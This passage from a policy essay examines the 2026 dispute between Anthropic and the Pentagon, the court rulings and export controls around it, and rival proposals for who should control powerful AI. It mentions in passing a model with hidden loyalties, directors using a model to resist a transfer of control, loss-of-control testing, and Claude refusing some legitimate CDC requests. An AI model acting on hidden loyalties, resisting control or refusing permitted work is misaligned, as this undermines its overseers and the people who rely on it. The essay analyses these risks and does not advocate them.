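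On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Sam Altman said the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees signed in a personal capacity.

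### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because Congress assigned challenges under one of the laws to the appeals court there. It won in California and lost in Washington.

The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, but it dropped the claim once the company showed that it could not access a model after delivering it. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

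The law before the appeals court dates from 2018 and is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld Hegseth's decision. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted by Bot Mutiny). Anthropic might have no switch to turn off an old model, but it shapes each new one through training, and the Pentagon can't use old models forever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

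The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the Pentagon, whatever it thought of Anthropic's views, had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Michael's memo of 2 March, the government's only written analysis, can support either court's conclusion. In it, Michael complains about the contract terms, but he also says Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" made the company riskier.

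Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it meant deception, and Anthropic had refused openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Their reading seems better, because if training a product to decline some tasks counts as manipulating it, nearly every AI company does so, and a defence secretary could exclude any of them.

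The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

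Both courts ruled only on how the government could treat a company that refused to help it. They did not decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or let AI choose whom to kill.

### Elected officials or the supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said those decisions belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a use of AI, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier could set its own limits, the military's capabilities would depend on whose software it had bought. One supplier might prohibit using its software for targeting and another for work on intercepted messages, and officers would have to keep track of these limits during a battle.

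Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful case for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the business and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because commanders can't be certain what it will do. This is a reasonable worry about software that soldiers depend on, since they would have no time to call the supplier during a drone attack on their base.

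The argument's weak point is the word "lawful". In practice, government lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may take years to correct them. The NSA's mass collection of phone records had a secret court's approval, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise it. A supplier that had agreed in 2010 to allow all lawful uses would have had no grounds to object to the collection.

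The argument also doesn't justify everything the government did. It gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. It doesn't justify stopping the caterer from using Claude, or stopping the housing and veterans' agencies, which don't fight battles.

Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons, where it was partly warning about its own product. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for conditions it hasn't tested, and most people would want it to. The case is weaker on surveillance. Anthropic knows better than Congress what Claude can do with a million location records, but that doesn't give it authority to decide how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Like a printer turning down a pamphlet, it can still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

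The printer's refusal matters little because there are other printers. If only one company could build powerful AI, by refusing it would be deciding what the state could do, and Hegseth would be right to complain of a veto. Anthropic had no such veto, because OpenAI was ready to sign within hours. A company's right to refuse is therefore easiest to defend when its refusal has the least effect.

### The same dispute with the parties swapped

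People who dislike the Trump administration may side with Anthropic for that reason alone. They can check whether this is their reason by considering a company that refuses a government they trust. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his satellite internet service, Starlink, near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he thought agreeing would make his company complicit in a major act of war. Many of Ukraine's supporters were appalled that one businessman could decide this.

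Musk refused for much the same reason as Anthropic, so anyone who defends one refusal and condemns the other needs to point to another difference, and the best one is timing. Anthropic's limits had been in its contract for two years before the dispute, so officers could plan around them, while Ukraine needed an answer in the middle of an operation. By this standard, Anthropic's two fixed limits are acceptable, but the real-time phone call Michael described would not be.

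The limits that AI suppliers set can also obstruct work that hardly anyone opposes. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A company whose owner distrusted vaccines might have been less willing to help.

For someone who trusts Anthropic, a useful comparison is a government coercing a company they distrust. In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington ruled on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors for self-driving cars, as a "Chinese military company". Few Americans would mind if the Pentagon stopped buying from Hesai. But the court held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it, although it left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

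Or suppose a Democratic president asks xAI for a version of Grok without some restriction that Musk cares about. Musk refuses and insults her online, and she orders every defence contractor to stop dealing with his companies. People who dislike Musk might enjoy this, but they would have to accept that the next president could do the same to a company they like.

A few principles apply to any company and government. A company may refuse to sell, or sell with limits it states in advance, and a government may buy elsewhere. Before a government labels a company a danger, it should give the company the evidence and let it reply. These principles would have allowed both Anthropic's refusal and an ordinary cancellation of its contract, but not the orders of 27 February.

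### The models that went offline in June

The government had demanded fewer limits on its own use of Claude, but in June 2026 it kept Anthropic's other customers from using the company's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls on the models took them off the market for about three weeks.

Export controls can affect customers at home as well as abroad. Under the usual American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country counts as an export. A company with millions of online users can't easily tell which of them are foreign, so it may have to switch a model off for everyone. The Biden administration had issued an earlier rule in January 2025 restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced models, but Trump's officials dropped it that May.

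The Commerce Department normally administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the usual duty to consult the public and from most ordinary review in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but a judge can't consider simply whether the decision was reasonable, as Lin did with Hegseth's.

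The earlier Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was a serious reason for caution about these models. But even officials with a good reason aren't accountable unless someone outside the executive can examine and reject it.

The slow pace of the courts also hindered any challenge. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin took 17 days to issue a temporary order and 171 days to reach a final decision, and the appeals court in Washington took 200 days. A restriction that lasts three weeks can end before a court has properly considered it.

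In March the government treated Anthropic as untrustworthy, and by June it was treating the company's products as too valuable or dangerous to spread. Between those months, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it. A government could sincerely hold all these positions about a powerful technology. Together they would let it keep a model for itself while deciding who else may have it and on what terms, and such exclusive access makes abuse of power easier.

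### Who had to explain

The decisions in the two episodes differed a good deal in who could demand an explanation and who could overturn them.

| Decision | Who made it | Who could demand an explanation | Who could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits | The company's leaders | Its board, or Congress if it held a hearing | Its board, or Congress by passing a law |
| The orders of 27 February and the designation under the older law | Trump and Hegseth | Lin, and Congress in the case of the designation | Lin, who did |
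| The designation under the 2018 law | Hegseth | The appeals court in Washington, and Congress | The appeals court, where two of three judges refused |
| The June export controls | The executive branch | Congress | The executive branch, Congress, or a court on narrow grounds |

The government disclosed the most in court. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the older designation only by suing. The lawsuit also revealed that Michael, who was negotiating with the company, had written the assessment of how dangerous the company was, although the Pentagon's rules assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. At one hearing, a judge asked the government's lawyer whether the government may cancel a contract solely to silence criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

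Congress did much less. The older law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees what milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and Congress neither asked for the missing explanation nor took any other action.

The courts could act because Anthropic had a complaint and the money to pursue it. Americans whose movements the Pentagon might track have no contract to lose and usually no way of knowing that it is watching them. A foreigner whom a machine kills by mistake has even less chance of a court hearing.

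### What one refusal can do

Anthropic's refusal made the public aware of two uses of AI that officials might otherwise have settled in a private contract. It also forced the government to defend its conduct in court. But the Pentagon still had other suppliers. Anthropic's limits had also depended on officials keeping their word, because the company couldn't see how they used the model.

Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A smaller company might have given in. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the full court leaves the September ruling in place, the next company will know the consequences of refusing before it decides. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence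 secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That claim is overstated, since courts can still review each designation, but judges who defer to the military will rarely overrule one. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interference with the Pentagon in wartime.

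A company can also change its mind. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unsafe development in the same month that it refused the Pentagon. It could drop its limits on surveillance after a change of leadership or a bad year, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

Congress could write both limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. Congress could instead decide, after an open debate, to allow one use or both. Anthropic would then find it harder to argue that the law had failed to keep up, but it could still refuse to sell.

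## Who should control powerful AI on each view

Legal limits on what the Pentagon may do with AI would not settle who builds the models or who can order the builder to stop. Proposals range from trusting the companies to banning powerful AI entirely. They differ mainly in who could remove or overrule the controller, and in what would happen if a rival such as China refused to take part.

### Companies under light rules

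Under the White House accord of September 2026, the six signatories keep control of their models and promise to check themselves. Mascellino reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump compared the document to "a constitution", according to Basu, but unlike most constitutions, it gives nobody outside the companies the power to overrule them.

Investors can pressure a company, but not always to be more cautious. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described how the company could come to be worth more than $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy the shares accept that risk in return for a possible profit, but everyone else bears it without that chance of profit. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which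 suggests he expects such decisions to be harder afterwards.

Employees may be a better check. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relay an Axios report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But threatening to resign works only while the company needs its employees, and AI is taking over more of their work.

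This arrangement would survive if China refused to join, because its requirements would do little to slow companies down. Its main weakness against rivals is theft, since each company protects its own models and a spy needs to get into only one company.

### Companies under a regulator

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test any model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

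Companies would then answer to the regulator, which would answer to Congress and the courts. The four dangers do not include abuse by the government, though, so the regulator could stop a model because it might help a terrorist make a virus, but not because the police planned to use it to watch every citizen.

Amodei proposes separate limits on the state. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk, and consider letting a court or legal panel switch off an autonomous army. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Officials then couldn't use an unreleased model against a citizen unless the citizen could use it too.

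Whether a regulator can stop a company depends on the details of the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework in which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. For example, if five developers each released six models a year, and CAISI had two teams that each took a month to test a model, it could test only 24 of the 30, and the other six could be released untested.

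The FAA has a mixed record as a regulator. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. A regulator can grow too close to the industry it oversees, and in this case foreign regulators provided a check that the FAA had not.

If China had no equivalent regulator, the United States would lose more of its lead the longer reviews took. On the earlier estimates of that lead, it could stay ahead despite a single 90-day delay, but probably not if every model were delayed by a year.

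### Whether the builders should set the pace

Amodei runs one of the companies that his proposals would regulate. Karpf objected in September 2026 that Amodei's plan for pacing would benefit Anthropic at every step, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his conscience conflicts with his commercial interests. He also sees past cases of industries designing their own regulation as a warning.

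Karpf's best example is the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works beside its staff and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and so may not want to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, somebody with a stake in the company will probably be paying them. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light in 2001. He argues that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of government fines.

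Amodei's later proposal to make evaluators compulsory answers part of this, since a company could no longer send them away, but it doesn't settle who pays them. One solution would be for a public agency to pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. Another would be to bar evaluators from working for a company they had recently inspected.

Other critics also want regulation without letting the companies design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises governments not to negotiate with the companies at all. It argues that Altman couldn't save the world even if he wanted to, because OpenAI and its partner Microsoft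 would resist if he tried to close the company, and might replace him. This is a good reason not to rely on even a trusted executive's promise to stop.

David Sacks attacks Amodei's plan from the opposite side, calling it "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often by keeping competitors out. Sacks told his followers that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in $20 million.

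The usual reply is to exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, the California and New York laws that Amodei supported place their duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute how well this protects them. A start-up might hope to grow past the threshold, or might buy access to a larger company's model at a price that includes part of the compliance cost. The exemption also creates a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

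Ojha defends Amodei differently in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, arguing that he called for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept doing so as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. That is decent evidence that he didn't invent the argument to protect a lead. It does little to show that the particular rules are good, because a sincere executive can still overlook how a rule suits his company.

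Sacks fears that big companies will write rules too strict for anyone else to follow, while Karpf fears they will write rules too weak to restrain themselves. Both could be right about different clauses of the same law. But Sacks would prefer that the companies police themselves, which would give the incumbents he worries about even more control. Amodei's knowledge is a reason for Congress to hear from him, as it hears from aircraft manufacturers, but not to let him choose the threshold or the inspectors. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and would need more technical staff of its own to do this well.

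### A single national project

Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee, expected the American government to take charge of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading laboratories would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay privately owned and work under contract, as arms manufacturers do. He would rather trust the constitution and the military chain of command than the head of a start-up. The commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to Congress in 2024 also suggested giving multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and giving the defence department first claim on supplies.

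The president can direct a company's work without owning it. During the Second World War the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under army direction, for a fee of one dollar. Seizing a company outright is harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't take over the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

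Pooling four equal laboratories would give the project four times the computing power of any one of them. It would work about twice as fast if research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimate implies. One guarded site would also be easier to defend than four companies, though a spy who got in would find everything in one place. However, rivals would notice the merger, and China's obvious response would be to pool its own laboratories' chips.

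In principle, Congress could cut off the money and a court could rule against the president, but secrecy makes both harder. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about some of the Manhattan Project's enormous plants. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve major uses of AI by the government, much as the Senate approves senior officials. This would partly make up for losing people's ability to refuse orders as AI replaces soldiers and civil servants. Requiring approval would at least force the executive to describe a system before using it. The rule would be hardest to apply to a national project, since officials could say that even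 the description was secret.

A single project also removes the competition that might expose an abuse. If one company's model has a hidden loyalty, researchers at another company might find it, but in a single project they would all work for the same director. The project would also leave no second supplier who could refuse an order, though such refusals achieved little in the Pentagon dispute.

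The earlier calculation of tyranny risk shows how small a loss of freedom would outweigh the extra speed. With a 90 percent chance of America being first, a 40 percent risk of tyranny if it was and a 90 percent risk if China was, the total came to 45 percent. Suppose a national project raises America's chance of being first to 95 percent. If *t* is the risk of tyranny after an American success, the project reduces the total only if

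0.95*t* + 0.05 × 0.9 < 0.45,

so *t* must stay below about 42.6 percent. On these invented numbers, the project is a mistake if concentrating control adds even three percentage points to the risk at home. If the chance of being first without the project were only 50 percent and the project raised it to 95, *t* could rise to about 64 percent. A national project is therefore much easier to defend for a country that is about to lose than for one that is well ahead.

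Governments have sometimes loosened their control of such projects, as when Congress moved the American nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission in 1947. But army officers couldn't have used atomic bombs to stop that transfer, while the directors of a powerful AI project might be able to use their model to stop a similar one.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei suggests that democracies form a coalition to build AI. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, agree on safety tests, share medical and economic benefits, and defend one another. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

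He is open about the military purpose. He writes that in a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, 10 million could work on strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He thinks a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which makes the coalition easier to join but harder to use against a member that misbehaves. Amodei doesn't name a court or council that would decide whether a government had broken the rule against repression. If an American president broke it, the other members could apply the most pressure through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling and servicing chip-making machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips. But these cutoffs would take time to hurt a country that already had millions of chips, and Taiwan would hesitate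 to offend its main protector.

Foreign citizens would gain a little from this. A Dutch voter could influence a government that America needed, but a Kenyan voter would have no such influence unless Kenya joined the coalition. Amodei wants the benefits of membership to attract countries like Kenya, which gives the coalition a reason to treat them well.

The coalition doesn't need China to join, since its members could keep building while restricting China's access to chips. But sharing models with many governments would give spies more places to steal them from, and a member hurrying to catch up with a rival might not wait for its allies. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that cut it off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

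### An international monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it, share its benefits fairly and ban all other advanced AI development, but companies could still build narrower systems. The proposal leaves open whether governments could ever agree to this.

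Governments have tried to design such a monopoly before. In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, led its technical advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. That March, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still do less dangerous work, such as medical research, under licence.

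The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors would have to judge whether each country's uranium plants were for electricity or weapons. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so a government seizing those on its territory would gain no great advantage and its neighbours would have time to respond.

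The United States would share its knowledge in stages. Delegates would first get the scientific facts they needed to negotiate. The authority would then learn American methods as it took over raw materials and production. American bombs would come last, and governments would decide when.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch's version kept the authority and added swift punishment for countries that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working.

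Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, which kept the veto, countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then negotiate control.

Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and factories, while America would still have had its bombs and known how to make more. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed, America would have destroyed its bombs without knowing what the Soviets were building. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, which did little to reassure either side.

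At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union worried about being outvoted in the new authority too, where America's friends would probably have had a similar majority. It could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks petered out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, although Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the American monopoly might last 20 years.

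The order of concessions may not have been decisive. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor began working five days before the vote. He might have refused any plan that let foreigners into Soviet factories. Still, Baruch's terms gave him an easy reason to refuse, because he would have had to give up his chance of a bomb while America kept its own bombs.

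An AI authority would face the same difficulty, although chips are easier to divide than atomic secrets. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one. Under Baruch's plan, China would hand over its unit before America gave up any of its nine, and under Gromyko's, America would go first. If instead each handed over a tenth of its original stock every month, America would have 4.5 units and China 0.5 after five months. If the deal broke down then, the ratio would still be nine to one. China might object to preserving that ratio, and neither side could hand over its research methods a tenth at a time or take them back if the other cheated.

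Such an authority would answer to governments more directly than to people. Brazilians who disliked its decisions could vote for a government that would object to them at its meetings, but Chinese citizens could not. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis endorsed the call, but the principle doesn't specify which humans should have control.

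MAGIC would also fail if a major power stayed out. Members would have banned their own companies from competing, so they would depend on one institution to stay ahead of a determined rival. That institution would need approval from many governments to change course, and spies from all of them might work there.

### Open models

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known case for distributing AI widely in July 2024, when Meta released a large Llama model for anyone to download and modify. He argued that open models would prevent a few companies from concentrating power, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could keep small bad actors in check. He added that closing models would not keep them from China, because a thief could carry one away on a thumb drive. Meta's licence terms were fairly generous, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence.

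People who have downloaded a model don't depend on its maker's goodwill. When export controls took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026, customers could do nothing, but officials couldn't have switched off copies people already had. Journalists could use an open model to read leaked files, and courts could have their own experts examine a model that the police relied on.

Groups with equal access to a model can still have very unequal power. Suppose a government with a million chips and a civil-liberties group with a hundred both run the same open model. The government can run ten thousand times as many copies, and it may also have a better, secret model. Open models therefore help citizens most where one capable assistant is enough, as in a court case, and least against mass surveillance or an automated army.

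Nobody could reverse a mistaken release. If a released model turned out to be good at designing viruses, its developer couldn't recall it, and a criminal would need only one copy. Whoever trained the model also still decides whether to release it. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to make open.

A rival can benefit from this arrangement without joining it, by downloading the models. Someone who accepts the rivalry argument would therefore see releasing frontier models openly as close to surrender. Someone who mainly fears a domestic tyrant might accept open release for models a year or two behind the frontier, once researchers have had time to study their dangers.

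### Nobody, under a ban

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress for as long as safety requires, potentially for decades. People could keep using today's safe applications. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

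Sixteen chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and almost two years to reach the higher one. A small company could therefore secretly break the rule on monitored training, but a forbidden run would be very slow. The higher limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

This plan would ban superintelligence, so nobody would control it. An Executive Council would govern the ban, with the United States and China as its first members and other powerful states joining later. Keeping the council small would let it change the limits quickly, but it would also let two governments decide what every other country could build. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement gives up the American lead and creates some paths to authoritarianism, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does.

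They also say that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The coalition would offer reluctant states security and access to permitted AI, and could threaten them with sanctions. Those measures might work on a small state, but they would do little to make China or the United States comply.

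The ban's strongest members could also still break out of it. Governments would know where all the large groups of chips were, but many of those chips would be in the United States. A president who abandoned the agreement could send the inspectors home and start training at once. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan dealt with a similar danger by spreading its nuclear plants between countries. An AI agreement could spread data centres in the same way, but the United States would have to agree to give up much of its advantage by moving or destroying many of its chips.

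### Where the two arguments lead

Applied strictly, the waiting argument rules out a company, because its own board is the only body certain to be able to overrule it. A regulator improves matters for the public but leaves the state's own use of AI largely unchecked. The American and Chinese governments have each failed at least two of the six tests of accountability, which rules out a national project in either country and a coalition centred on America. A smaller democracy might do better on the tests, but it would need other countries' chips and might not be able to protect a powerful model from theft.

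That leaves a ban or a new institution. The new institution would have to pass the same tests, which is difficult if its member governments fail them. American and Chinese vetoes would help stop either country from using the institution against the other, but the two could still agree to let each use AI against its own citizens. So people would need some way to challenge the institution themselves. Countries can accept such challenges, since individuals can sue any of the Council of Europe's 46 member states in the European Court of Human Rights. Russia, however, ignored many of the court's rulings before the Council expelled it in 2022.

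A ban avoids choosing who controls powerful AI, but it needs a strong enforcer, so the circularity objection applies again. A ban is also unstable. The more completely it works, the more any one government could gain by breaking it, because nobody else would have a powerful model to respond with. A supporter of waiting therefore has to care about who holds the chips during the ban as well as who holds the models afterwards.

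The rivalry argument initially supports giving control to whoever in one's own bloc can build fastest, which at present means companies under light rules. If China pooled its laboratories' chips, supporters would have a reason to merge America's laboratories. If Chinese spies kept stealing models, supporters would have a reason to move the work to secure military sites. Each step is a sensible response to the rival, but together they lead from several competing companies to one secret project under the president.

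A secret national project would therefore weaken the checks that make supporters prefer an American victory. They could hold off on a merger while America is clearly ahead and, if one becomes necessary, insist on congressional inspectors from the first day.

Supporters of the two arguments disagree about some of the proposals more than the arguments require. A regulator with power over companies and a separate law binding the state would not fully satisfy either side, but together they would give supporters of waiting more oversight than exists now and let supporters of the rivalry argument keep most of the American lead. A coalition with a court that could suspend a member would improve accountability further but would be slower and harder to create. The table assumes that governments carry out each proposal as designed.

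| Controller | Answerable at home | Answerable abroad | Robust to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under light rules | Weakly, to boards and investors | Hardly at all | Yes, apart from theft and copying |
| Companies under a regulator | Companies are, but the state's own use needs separate laws | Only through foreign regulators | Yes, if reviews are short |
| A single national project | Only if Congress and the courts can see inside | No | Yes at first, but rivals may merge too |
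| A coalition of democracies | Through each member's own institutions | Partly, to other members | Yes, while chip controls work |
| An international monopoly | Indirectly, through governments | Yes, to member governments | No, if a major power stays out |
| Open models | No one can recall a model | No one can recall a model | No, since rivals get the models too |
| Nobody, under a ban | Enforcers answer to their own governments | Partly, to foreign inspectors | No, if a major power stays out |
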